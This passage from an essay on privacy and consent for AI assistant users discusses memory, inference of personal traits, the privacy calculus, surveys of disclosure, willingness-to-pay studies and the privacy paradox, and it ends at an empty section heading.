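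This small test compared wordings and did not check whether ChatGPT would have saved less information. The tool also suits some questions better than others. Someone who wants general advice on quitting cannabis loses little by leaving out personal details, but the woman's age and medicine may affect what her numbness means, so omitting them could get her a worse answer.

### What an agreement to memory leaves open

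In Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person who gives informed consent substantially understands what she is authorizing. Although a company can describe memory in a sentence or two, it cannot tell her in advance what profile her conversations will produce.

An assistant's profile of a user may include things the user never said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, which keeps facts the user has stated, from inference, which draws conclusions from them. In its example, Alice asks an assistant to help her write to her manager to request sick leave. She has not described her position at work, how she gets on with her manager, or her health, but a model could plausibly infer something about all three.

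Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories, then had the users rate 215 of these inferences. The participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 on a five-point scale, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 1.7 for inferences that people found intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for those they found intrusive but expected. This difference matters for consent because someone who is surprised by an inference probably did not have it in mind when she agreed to let the assistant use memory.

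Participants' comfort also depended on who used an inference and why. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used the inference to improve conversations, but 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on participants' behalf. One participant said help with emails was worth the intrusion, having "basically, like, consented and signed away that violation". That person had weighed a known benefit against a harm they could at least describe, which comes fairly close to authorization. That authorization would not extend to personalized advertising that draws on the same memories. The researchers' own tool made these inferences, so the study shows what chat histories can reveal and how people feel about it, but not what OpenAI itself infers.

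Harmless facts can also become revealing in combination. If the woman asks about numb fingers in March, the side effects of a medicine in April and disability insurance in May, her questions together suggest a worker who expects to lose her income. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from just one conversation, so leaving out a name would not necessarily keep a user's life private.

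Search and video histories can also reveal personal traits, so an assistant's profile adds to a problem that users of search engines already have. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compared the ChatGPT, Google Search and YouTube records of 212 people in India. ChatGPT logs gave the best predictions of age, education and voting preference, but other records did better on gender, religion and income. The predictions were far from perfect, scoring 0.78 for education and only about 0.5 for age and voting preference on a scale where 1 means no errors. Even when a guess about someone's politics is wrong, it can be as unwelcome as a correct one.

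An assistant can bring up accurate information in the wrong setting. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting where a person shared it. A patient expects her doctor to pass her symptoms to a specialist, but not to her landlord. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to interpret interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant advised a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. The participant had given up correcting it. The same person kept a separate persona for nutrition, but when they asked where to have dinner with a friend, the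 assistant objected that a suggestion did not fit their diet.

These are mostly annoyances, because the information went back to the person who had supplied it. The stakes are higher when the assistant writes to somebody else. A 2025 benchmark called CIMemories gives models invented user profiles and asks them to do tasks such as applying for a bank loan. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that the benchmark labels which facts would be inappropriate to share in each task, such as medical history in a loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models violated these norms for up to 69% of the attributes tested. That was the worst rate, and it comes from tests using invented people and models that are now a year or more old. A user can also read a draft before sending it, though she has less chance to if the assistant sends messages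 for her.

Finally, the woman cannot consent for other people. If she mentions that her sister has multiple sclerosis, because family history might explain the numbness, the assistant's memory could store that fact, although the sister may never have used the assistant and has no setting to change. *IDP-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models protect such information, uses the established term "interdependent privacy" for this problem. It also arises at work. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants, who did research for clients, found that the assistant had begun to treat a client's information as the participant's own, associating them with organizations where they had never worked.

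When a woman tells an assistant about her sister's diagnosis, the company may keep it and also use it in training if the woman has left that setting on. A doctor also records a family history without asking the family, but does so to treat the patient and owes her confidentiality. Asking the woman for consent more clearly wouldn't help her sister. The sister would benefit more if the system did not save health information about people other than the user.

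### What users value, and how much they can control

Despite these problems, memory can be a relief. Seven of Taheri and colleagues' 12 participants welcomed an assistant that remembered information about their disability or body between conversations. A blind participant who was about to pay for ChatGPT said, "I don't want to keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see". Two others put up with repeating themselves to protect their privacy. One used ChatGPT without an account, and the other repeated their instructions in every session. For people who need the same adjustment every time, agreeing to memory is a sensible choice, even though it makes switching to another assistant harder.

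On average, the benefit of memory is less clear. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to their own past questions, with and without the use of their personal memories. They preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%, and saw no difference in the rest. When the researchers told the models to use memory only where it would meaningfully improve the answer, participants preferred the answer with memory slightly more often, by 43.3% to 40.6%. When the researchers told the models to use memory wherever possible, participants preferred the answer without it, by 49.3% to 34.6%. The participants built their memory profiles specially for the study, partly by typing in recent events, and the researchers chose questions where memory made a large difference, so these figures don't measure how well ChatGPT's own memory feature works.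 They suggest that a user gains more from an assistant that draws on her profile sparingly.

In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) asked 20 people at a US university to build personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts, then privately review the memories ChatGPT had saved about them. The study concerns software development, but six participants listed no programming experience. Fifteen already knew that information could pass between conversations, though only 12 knew of features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Six participants had no saved memories, either because they had switched the feature off or because ChatGPT had saved nothing.

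The other 14 generally found their memories accurate, though some were out of date or came from a single conversation that had meant little to them. They were more concerned about whether ChatGPT should have kept the information at all. One found a date of birth and planned to delete it. Some liked having ChatGPT keep track of a project but did not want it to keep personal facts across unrelated conversations; one said, "I want it to feel like a machine". Another was happy for the company to collect information as long as the personalization worked. The participants were few and young, but their reactions show that a single switch for all of memory fits these preferences badly, because someone who wants help continuing a project has not necessarily agreed to a record of her birthday.

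Seeing the stored facts also doesn't show users everything those facts affect. Thirteen participants noticed that ChatGPT had personalized the text of their websites, but nobody mentioned the design or the code. In a separate experiment without memory, Entezami and Endres had two models generate 800 websites from requests that differed only in the user's name and age. The models varied the text, design and code. In the sample of personal sites the researchers examined closely, the models used pink and purple only for women. A name and an age seem harmless, so a user who checked the list of stored facts would see no reason to remove them.

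OpenAI gives users considerable control over ChatGPT's memory. They can turn memory off and keep using ChatGPT, so memory can meet the test of voluntary consent more easily than a data use they must accept to get an answer. They can read and correct a memory summary, delete saved entries, and sometimes see which past chat or email contributed to an answer. If they turn off the use of past chats, OpenAI schedules what it remembered from those chats for deletion within 30 days. Consent to memory is therefore easier to revoke than consent to training, because the effects of training remain in a finished model.

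But the summary omits some of what ChatGPT can use, and the list of sources may not show everything that shaped an answer. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but does not delete its source. If the woman deletes her chat about the numb fingers, a separate saved memory of it can remain. To remove the fact, she has to delete both, along with any other chat, file or connected email that mentions it. A temporary chat creates no memories, but it can still use existing ones unless she chooses otherwise beforehand.

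These controls help people who know about them and keep using them. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues in which few people used AI assistants' privacy controls and many misunderstood what deleting their data would do. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants regularly checked and corrected an assistant's memory, and another had never looked at it. A third, who was careful to ask only general questions and had never mentioned a disability, learned during the interview that assistants had a memory.

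## How people weigh the benefits of disclosure against its risks

Whether the woman with the numb fingers mentions her medicine or bothers to change a privacy setting depends partly on what she expects to gain and what she fears could go wrong. Researchers in marketing and information systems have studied such judgments for decades, mostly among online shoppers, and have recently begun studying people who use AI assistants. Their work is relevant to consent because a company can treat a user's disclosure as evidence that she found the exchange worthwhile.

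### The privacy calculus

Most of this research starts from the privacy calculus, the theory that people disclose personal information when they expect the benefits to exceed the risks to their privacy. Laufer and Wolfe set out an early version in 1977, and later researchers applied it to commerce. In *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust* (1999), Culnan and Armstrong asked when customers would let companies build profiles of them. In *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions* (2006), Dinev and Hart tested a model of online buying on data from 369 people. They found that privacy concerns discouraged people from buying online, but that trust in the internet and a personal interest in what it offered could together outweigh the risks people perceived.

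In its simplest form, the rule is to disclose when

B > p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

where B is the benefit a person expects, each h is a harm that might follow, and each p is the probability she assigns to that harm. Suppose the woman values an answer about her hand at 10, in whatever units she likes. She sees a 5% chance that her employer will learn about the numbness, which would cost her 100, and a 20% chance of tiresome advertisements, which would cost her 5. Her expected harm is 0.05 × 100 + 0.20 × 5 = 6, so she types the question. If she put the first probability at 10%, the expected harm would be 11 and she would keep quiet. Her decision depends on a number that she has no good way to check.

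Beke, Eggers and colleagues (2022), in *Consumers’ Privacy Calculus*, turned the idea into a questionnaire. Respondents rate each possible consequence of a company's data collection from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive), since some people enjoy personalization that others find intrusive. They also rate how likely each consequence is, from 1 to 7. The researchers multiply the two ratings and add up the products. They started testing with 61 consequences and kept 34, covering performance, time, money, feelings, social standing and security. They report that the total predicts acceptance of data collection better than existing measures of privacy concern or trust do. This is plausible, because a measure of concern leaves out the benefits.

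The theory requires only that people respond to larger benefits and more likely harms roughly as the rule predicts, whether or not they calculate consciously. There are exceptions. *Understanding situational online information disclosure as a privacy calculus* reports that a cash reward could make people less willing to disclose information to an unfamiliar online seller if the information had little relevance to the purchase. The offer may have made them suspicious, raising the perceived risk along with the benefit.

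### Trust and perceived control

Customers rarely see what a company does with their information, so they have to guess how likely the benefits and harms are, and their guess depends on how far they trust the company. Culnan and Armstrong describe customers as relying on strangers to act on their behalf. They found that when customers were told explicitly that a company followed fair information practices, privacy concern no longer distinguished those willing to be profiled from those who were unwilling. These customers are equally confident whether or not the company keeps its word, but they have good reason to worry less only if it does.

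People's sense of control over their information also affects how risky disclosure seems to them. Dinev, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Information privacy and correlates*, treat people's sense of privacy as depending on how much control they think they have over their information and how much risk they perceive. A ChatGPT user who believes that deleting a chat erases everything in it will feel safer typing. But a separate saved memory can survive the deletion, so the risk is greater than she thinks.

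### What surveys of AI users can show

Most studies of disclosure to AI systems rely on questionnaires, and many use a statistical method called structural equation modeling. Researchers ask several questions about each attitude, combine the answers into a score, and draw arrows between the scores to show which attitudes they think influence others. Software then estimates a coefficient for each arrow. A coefficient of 0.5 from empathy to trust means that, among people who are alike on the other attitudes with arrows to trust, those who score one standard deviation higher on empathy score, on average, half a standard deviation higher on trust.

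Niu and Mazhar (2026), in *Decoding user disclosure intentions in generative AI*, applied this method to a survey of 1,034 users of text-based AI systems in China, conducted over two days in January 2025. They worked from a model of technology acceptance but included trust and privacy concern. They also asked whether people thought the AI could plan and carry out tasks on its own (perceived autonomy), and whether they thought it could understand, value and respond to them (perceived empathy). People who perceived more autonomy or more empathy had a stronger intention to disclose.

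The direct link from perceived empathy to intention to disclose was 0.143. People who perceived more empathy also had fewer privacy concerns (−0.335), and people with fewer concerns were much more willing to disclose (−0.541). Multiplying those two coefficients gives an indirect link of 0.181, larger than the direct link. The indirect link through trust was only 0.048 (0.504 × 0.095). The pattern for autonomy was similar, with a direct link of 0.160 and indirect links of 0.174 through privacy concerns and 0.020 through trust.

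In this model, lower privacy concern accounts for about half of the association between empathy and disclosure. That is a problem for consent, because a user can't learn from an assistant's understanding manner who will read her messages or how long the company will keep them. Niu and Mazhar nevertheless advise developers to build in empathy, partly because it can increase information sharing.

Trust mattered more in a smaller survey. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure Intention in Generative AI*, analyzed questionnaires from 302 people, most of them under 36, and found that trust was the strongest of three predictors. The wording of the questions may account for some of the difference, because a person can trust an assistant's answers without trusting the company with her data. Qiu and colleagues asked largely whether people trusted the AI to protect their information and handle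 it as promised, while Niu and Mazhar asked mostly whether its answers were believable and accurate.

*LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studied willingness to disclose health information to a chatbot in a representative Dutch sample of 1,388 adults. Each participant imagined two situations, such as a person with anemia asking about the symptoms, or a person with an eating disorder photographing a psychologist's letter and asking for a summary. Participants who saw greater benefits were more willing to disclose, and those who saw greater risks were less willing, though the effect of perceived risks was weaker. Average willingness was 2.61 on a five-point scale, slightly below the midpoint.

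The sensitivity of the condition made no significant difference to willingness to disclose, although a simple version of the calculus would predict more caution about more sensitive conditions. One possible reason is that someone with a stigmatized condition has more to lose from exposure but also more to gain from a listener who will not judge.

| Study | Perceived benefit | Privacy concern or perceived risk | Trust |
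|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and Mazhar | Not in the model | −0.54 | 0.10 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 0.18 | −0.24 | 0.31 |
| Beets and colleagues | 0.46 | −0.18 | Not in this model |

The table shows each factor's standardized association with willingness to disclose. Every sign agrees with the privacy calculus, but the sizes are hard to compare. Beets and colleagues asked about the risks of chatbots in general, including risks unrelated to privacy. Nearly a quarter of Qiu and colleagues' sample had never used generative AI, so their answers weren't based on experience with it.

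These surveys measured attitudes and intentions at one moment, so they cannot establish what caused what. Someone who has already told an assistant about her debts may decide afterwards that it is trustworthy, and a model in which disclosure leads to trust could fit the same data. The coefficients also describe differences between people, whereas the privacy calculus is a theory about how one person decides. Worried people could disclose less even if nobody weighs benefits against risks before typing.

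### An experiment with known and unknown risks

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, came closer to real decisions by paying 610 people according to their choices in a simulated online shop. Participants could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins (50 coins equaled $1) or let an AI system personalize one worth 35 coins. To get the personalized basket, they had to submit three facts about themselves, and doing so might later cost them 30 coins.

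The cause of that loss varied. In two versions, participants' data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge them more. Some of these participants submitted their preferences, such as their attitude to risk, and others submitted their gender, age and income range. In a third, neutral version, participants submitted the same demographic data, but the loss came from a random surcharge, not a leak. The money at stake was the same in all three versions, so a difference between the leak versions and the neutral one should reflect a dislike of the leak itself.

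The researchers told half of the participants that the probability of the loss was 30%. The others learned only that it lay somewhere between 10% and 50%. At 30%, personalization was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, clearly more than the standard 20. Even at 50% it was worth 20, so a person who cared only about average winnings had no reason to refuse it. This is how many chose personalization:

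| Probability of losing 30 coins | Random surcharge | Leak of preference data | Leak of demographic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 30% | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Between 10% and 50% | 56% | 42% | 34% |

People treated a possible leak much like any other gamble when they knew its probability, but it deterred many of them when they knew only a range for that probability. Vagueness alone cannot explain this, since it did not deter people who faced the random surcharge. The difference between the two kinds of data was not statistically significant.

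Erlei and colleagues suggest that people who knew only the range assumed nearly the worst case. At a probability of 50%, the average gain disappears, so even a mild dislike of leaks would be enough to lead someone not to disclose. Participants in the leak versions did report feeling more betrayed than those who faced the surcharge.

Earlier research suggests the opposite. Erlei and colleagues cite work by Acquisti and Grossklags in which people valued their information less when they were unsure who would receive it and for what purpose. The two results may be compatible. All participants in the simulated shop read a warning about the leak just before they chose, while a person asking an assistant about her hand may not have any particular harm in mind. Uncertainty could make people more cautious only when they are already thinking of a danger.

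Participants could also bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. Those who had chosen personalization bid 17.7 coins on average and the others 13.6, although the label was worth at most 15 coins in expected winnings. The researchers see this as a strong demand for certainty. However, bids could range from 0 to 30, so a participant who just picked the middle would have bid the same 15 coins as one who had calculated the label's maximum value.

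People whose data had leaked in the first round were more likely to choose personalization in the second, which Erlei and colleagues tentatively attribute to habituation or resignation. A simpler explanation is that only people who had chosen personalization the first time could suffer a leak, so they were already inclined towards it. A leak also cost only 60 cents, and no human saw anyone's data, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people would weigh the exposure of a medical history. It is still good evidence that the way people learn about a risk can change their choice.

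### What American users would pay

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) estimated what particular data uses are worth to people. In June 2026, Zou used Prolific to survey 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month, and weighted their answers to match the age and education of American AI users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of respondents and Gemini for 25%.

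Each person made six choices between two imaginary monthly plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, in whether humans reviewed conversations, in whether the company trained on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou analyzed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard model for choices among alternatives. It assumes that plan *j* has a certain value, or utility, for person *i*:

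Uᵢⱼ = β_review × Reviewⱼ + β_train × Trainⱼ + β_ads × Adsⱼ + β_price × Priceⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Each β measures how much a feature adds to or takes away from the plan's appeal, and ε covers everything about the choice that the other terms leave out. If V stands for the utility without ε, the probability that a person chooses plan *j* is

exp(Vⱼ) ÷ the sum of exp(V) over the plans on offer.

Zou divided a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient to get its value in dollars. People dislike both human review and paying, so both coefficients are negative and their ratio is positive. This ratio is the most extra that people would pay each month to avoid review.

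| Feature of the plan | Average monthly value | Value for tasks that are not sensitive | Value for highly sensitive tasks | Choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | Little change | Little change | 16% |
| No training | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 | 16% |

Price was the main reason for the remaining 38% of choices. Suppose a company charges $4 a month more for a plan without training than for an otherwise identical plan. The average user gains only $2.97 of value from the more expensive plan, so she would be $1.03 worse off and would choose the cheaper one. If the extra $4 bought a plan without human review instead, she would be $7.20 better off and would choose it.

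Users disagree more than the averages suggest. In Zou's results, each extra dollar lowers the chance that someone chooses a plan by about one percentage point. If users would otherwise split evenly between the two plans, roughly 49 in 100 would still pay $4 to avoid training, and about 57 in 100 would pay it to avoid human review. The result for training reverses for sensitive conversations. Someone in the position of the woman with the numb fingers might value avoiding training at $4.35, slightly more than the $4 it costs.

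Zou concludes that people mind a person reading their words far more than a model learning from them. Yet companies give users more control over training. ChatGPT users, for example, can opt out of training but not every kind of human review. Respondents may have put a low value on avoiding training because they did not know that it can involve human review.

More than 80% of respondents said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their own assistant trained on them, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Zou counted how many of five protective measures each person had used: temporary chats, deleting history, memory controls, using an assistant without signing in, and paying for a plan for privacy reasons. Zou then used a regression to estimate how this count varied with people's knowledge, attitudes,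 and other characteristics.

Knowing the training policy was associated with 0.341 more protective measures, and each additional point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with 0.167 more. Concern can differ by up to four points, which corresponds to 0.668 more measures, nearly twice the figure for knowledge. Zou's conclusion from these results, that protection depends on knowledge and not on concern, is therefore too strong. But about 80% of users rated their concern at 4 or 5, so most of them differ by at most one point, and for two typical users, knowing the policy predicts the number of measures better than concern does.

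People who already want to turn training off may look up the policy for that reason, so teaching people the policy would not necessarily make them protect themselves. The regression explains only 18% of the variation in protective measures, so most of the difference between careful and careless users comes from factors it does not include.

In the survey, 41% of people who had heard of Claude but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. That gap of 35 points was larger than ChatGPT's, which was 24. People may come to trust an assistant by using it, or may choose one they already trust. If use does build trust, it probably does so through the quality of the answers, since ordinary use gives people little chance to see how a company treats their data.

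The dollar figures call for caution because respondents chose between imaginary plans and did not pay for them. Zou describes the amounts as relative values, not market prices. Only 32% of ChatGPT users and 18% of Gemini users had a paid plan, so many respondents were setting prices for something they normally get free. The estimates also exclude cases where respondents rejected both plans, and those rejections may have come from the people who disliked the terms most. People who answer surveys for money may also be more relaxed about sharing information than other users. Zou works at Profound, a commercial analytics firm, so confirmation by researchers without a stake in the market would be welcome. The order of the three features is probably more reliable than the amounts, because the gaps between the amounts are large.

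People put very different prices on their data when asked in other ways. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, even a subscription worth $200 a month did not overcome people's reluctance to open their email and devices to a chatbot, though that request was much broader than training on chats. But Erlei and colleagues also point to earlier research in which people demanded considerable sums to reveal sensitive facts, yet refused to pay small sums to protect the same facts. The value people put on privacy therefore depends partly on whether they already have it or have to buy it.

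### When the numbers are missing

All of these studies gave people information they lack in ordinary use. The participants in the simulated shop knew what a leak would cost and had at least a range for its probability, and Zou's respondents saw the data practices listed beside the price. The woman at her keyboard has a fairly good idea of B, the benefit of an answer, but very little information about the risks on the other side of the rule.

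A user deciding what to disclose does not know how likely each harm is. Companies do not generally tell her the chance that someone will read her chats. Past breaches at other companies are a poor guide to the risk at this one, and nobody can reliably estimate the chance that an insurer will one day want to know what she typed. If the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, her expected harm could be far below the benefit or far above it. She can still decide, but her decision will mostly reflect her mood and her general trust in the company.

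Many of the harms are also delayed, perhaps by years, while the user gets an answer in seconds. Beets and colleagues suggest that perceived benefits counted for more than perceived risks in their study partly because some risks become apparent only after the damage is done. Caring less about distant harms is not irrational in itself. Someone who discounts the future by 20% a year would treat a loss of 100 in five years as a loss of about 33 today. But some harms come from uses that do not exist at the time of disclosure, so people cannot take them into account even at a discount. Someone who confided in ChatGPT in 2024 could not have weighed its advertising, which OpenAI began testing in 2026.

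A third difficulty is that disclosures to an assistant accumulate. Qiu and colleagues contrast the single authorization typical of older platforms with conversations in which people add details turn by turn to get better answers. If each answer about her fingers, her medicine and disability insurance is worth 5 to the woman, and each message alone carries an expected harm of 1, she sends all three. But the expected harm from what the messages reveal together might be 20, more than the 15 she gained.

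In principle, the calculus can handle this if she counts everything the third message reveals in combination with the first two as part of its harm. That harm is 18 here if the first two add nothing to each other's harm, so she would not send the third. But she would need to remember what she had said in earlier months and predict what someone could infer from all of it, which hardly anyone can do. An assistant with memory makes this even harder, because its profile of her can include things she has forgotten saying.

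### Whether a favorable balance amounts to consent

Suppose a user did have all the numbers on benefits and risks, and the benefits were greater. One could argue that her consent would then be as meaningful as consent can be, because she knows her own interests best and overriding her judgment would be paternalistic. People consent to surgery for much the same reason, accepting a known risk for a likely benefit. A company that offers a useful service on terms people find worthwhile has not obviously wronged them.

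The privacy calculus predicts what people will do, but it doesn't establish that they have consented. A man who hands his wallet to a robber has weighed his options correctly, since his life is worth more to him than his cash, yet he has not consented to the loss. Although an assistant company is not a robber, the example shows that a person can make the best available choice without authorizing what follows.

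Consent does not require a favorable balance of benefits and risks either. In Faden and Beauchamp's example, a young woman authorized surgery to give a kidney to her twin, even though it might have left her worse off by any measure of her own health. Similarly, a patient might let a company train on her conversations because she hopes to help other patients, even if she expects nothing in return.

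Dependence widens the gap between weighing a disclosure and consenting to it. If refusing a data use means losing the assistant, a dependent user also has to count that loss, D. She will accept whenever B + D is greater than the expected harm, so the more she depends on the assistant, the worse the terms she will accept. D counts as a benefit in the calculus, even though the company has not improved its offer. Under the test of voluntariness, a large D is a reason to doubt that she agreed freely. If a survey found dependent users more willing to disclose, their willingness could therefore reflect satisfaction, a lack of alternatives, or both.

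The calculus also combines uses of data that consent should treat separately. Suppose an assistant's answers are worth $20 a month to a user, and she would pay $2.97 to avoid training on her data, the average in Zou's study. If she can get the answers only by allowing training, she is still $17.03 ahead, so she accepts. But if the company had asked her about training separately, and refusing changed neither the price nor the answers, she would have refused.

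## Why people who worry about privacy still disclose

Many people disclose personal information soon after saying that they worry about what companies do with it. Suppose the woman with the numb fingers told a pollster last month that no company should store what she says about her health. Tonight she describes her symptoms to an assistant without changing any settings. Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for this gap between people's stated concern about privacy and what they disclose or do to protect it. The gap matters for consent because a company could treat her message and unchanged settings as better evidence of what she wants than her answer to the pollster.

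### How researchers found the gap

Much of the early evidence came from studies of shopping. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes several studies that divided people by how concerned they were about privacy and then had them shop in a simulated online store. Both groups disclosed the same amount. In another experiment, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card, even when the data might become public. When participants could choose between two stores that differed only in price and the information they requested, they tended to buy from the cheaper one even if it asked for more sensitive information. When prices were equal, they had no preference.

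These studies mostly compare a general worry with one particular purchase. Norberg, Horne and Horne, whose 2007 article Cofone cites, made a closer comparison between what people said they would disclose and what they disclosed when someone later asked. People disclosed more than they had said they would. This does not show that they were insincere, because someone filling in a questionnaire has to imagine the request without the person making it or the reason given for it, and may predict their own behavior badly.

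Later results were mixed. Spyros Kokolakis's 2017 review, *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour*, covers studies that support the paradox and others that challenge it. In the surveys of AI users by Niu and Mazhar and by Zou, people who worried more were somewhat more cautious. So concern seems to make some difference, though much less than people's stated worries might suggest.

### A test with 3,000 students

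In the fall of 2014, a student club offered $100 in Bitcoin to each of the 4,494 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hoping to encourage its use on campus, and 3,108 signed up. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, used the sign-up process to compare what students said about privacy with what they did. Students first rated how much they cared whether their peers, their digital wallet provider or the government could track their transactions. They then signed up through a process that varied at random in three ways.

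In the first variation, the form asked every student for the email addresses of five friends. It also offered half the students a free pizza to share if they named three. The researchers counted students as protecting their friends if every address they gave was invalid. Among the 1,543 students who saw both requests, about 5% protected their friends when no pizza was offered and 2.5% did when it was. Students who had rated privacy highly responded to the pizza much as everyone else did.

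The offer of pizza halved the number of students who protected their friends, but about 95% gave at least one valid address without it, so the offer changed the behavior of only about 40 people. The researchers checked the addresses against an online directory, so the students mainly revealed who their friends were. Asking students to name friends to share a pizza with is also a more natural request than asking them to name friends for a directory of Bitcoin users. And the students were giving away their friends' privacy more than their own, so the result is weak evidence of how much they valued theirs.

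The second variation was the order of the four digital wallets on the sign-up page. When a bank-like wallet was listed first, 78% of students chose it, compared with 65% when it was lower. Half the students saw a fuller comparison of the wallets' privacy, security and convenience, but this did little to weaken the effect of the order. The researchers classed 42% of students as having a strong preference for privacy from the government, yet only 9% chose the kind of wallet hardest for the government to track. The two figures don't plainly contradict each other, because this kind of wallet recorded every transaction on a public ledger, and the bank-like wallets made it easier to convert Bitcoin into dollars.

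In the third variation, half the students read about encryption software that could hide messages from governments and internet providers. In the experiment, the software protected only the message in which a student submitted a wallet address, not later transactions. Keeping a wallet separate from a traditional bank account makes government tracking harder, but among students with bank-like wallets, those who had read about the software were about four percentage points less likely to keep the two separate. The reassurance may have made them less careful, though Athey and colleagues call these results only suggestive.

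They also point out that their findings support two opposite conclusions. One is that people want privacy but small temptations and obstacles lead them to give it up, so they need more protection than notice and choice provide. The other is that people say they want privacy when they give up nothing by saying so, and their behavior shows how little they value it. The wallet result does not fit the second conclusion well, because a student who picks a wallet because it is listed first has not shown how much they value privacy.

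In a later version of the study, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) conclude that notice and choice are unlikely to be effective, since extra information did not stop students from going against their stated preferences. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one information screen at one university. But if the order of a list can change the choices of 13 students in 100, taking the first option is weak evidence of authorization.

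### Rival explanations and what they mean for consent

Researchers have explained the gap in at least six ways, which have different consequences for consent. The table shows how the woman might explain her own behavior under each.

| Explanation | What she might say | What follows for her consent |
|---|---|---|
| She cares little | "I don't mind if they keep it" | Her inaction roughly matches her wishes, though she has not authorized any particular use |
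| She gives later harm too little weight | "I'll worry about that tomorrow" | She may understand the terms and still regret agreeing |
| She does not know | "Can people read this?" | Her agreement fails the test of understanding |
| She is resigned | "They know everything about me anyway" | She is submitting to the terms more than choosing them |
| She is cynical | "They'll do what they like, whatever I click" | She does not believe that refusing would work, so the option to refuse means little to her |
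| There is no contradiction | "I told it because I needed an answer" | Her message is not evidence about any other use |

Surveys let people ask for privacy without paying for it, which supports the first explanation. But in one experiment that Cofone describes, people wanted 5.47 times as much money to let their information become public as they would pay to keep it private. The average ratio for other goods is 2.92. Zou's average respondent would pay $2.97 a month to keep their data out of AI training. If the same 5.47 ratio applied, that person might ask for about $16 a month to allow it (5.47 × $2.97). The same person could therefore seem indifferent to privacy when she has to make the effort to opt out, but protective of it when the company has to persuade her to opt in.

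The second explanation usually relies on present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose the woman values an answer at 10, expects the disclosure to cause harm she values at 15 next year, and halves the weight of anything that is not immediate. Tonight she compares 10 with 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so she types her question. If she had been surveyed a week ago, both the answer and the harm would have been in the future, so she would have compared 5 with 7.5 and decided to keep quiet. Her survey answer and her behavior would then conflict even though her values had not changed.

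Cofone ran an online experiment to test whether people disclose because they give in to temptation or because they cannot tell how risky disclosure is. People who know that they give in to temptation should want to bind themselves in advance, while people who face an uncertain risk should want to keep their options open so that they can respond to what they learn. Participants preferred flexibility to commitment, and Cofone concludes that uncertainty drives their choices and that their behavior is not paradoxical. The result doesn't rule out temptation, because people who don't foresee being tempted have no reason to bind themselves.

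If Cofone is right, people need better information about risks and a chance to change their minds later, which Cofone takes as an argument for the right to be forgotten. For assistant users, that right would be more useful for saved chats and memories than for messages already used in training.

The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term "digital resignation" for the state of people who want control over their information but have come to feel that they cannot have it. Resignation can look like indifference, since resigned and indifferent users both leave the settings alone. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, however, the resigned user assents without authorizing anything. Cynicism adds distrust of the company, which may lead a user to tell it less.

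Finally, some scholars deny that there is a paradox. According to Cofone, Solove argued in 2021 that it is an illusion that arises because researchers fail to distinguish particular decisions from general attitudes. A man who leaves his front door unlocked while he collects the mail is making a judgment about the next two minutes, not about how much he values his home. Likewise, the woman's message shows that she thought this disclosure worthwhile tonight, but not how much she values privacy.

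*Breaking the Privacy Paradox* goes further and argues that people do not lose their privacy simply by disclosing information. People who still expect a company to respect certain limits after they have told it something are not contradicting themselves by going online. This follows from Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on where information goes next.

What people do can still count against their claim to care about privacy. If someone knows about a protective setting that works and has no drawbacks for her, and still never uses it, we have some reason to think she does not mind the data use it would prevent. Without this limit, the arguments above could excuse any behavior, because they would treat every choice as relevant only to its own context. Research on assistant users lets us ask how many people knowingly leave such a setting unused.

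### What assistant users say and do

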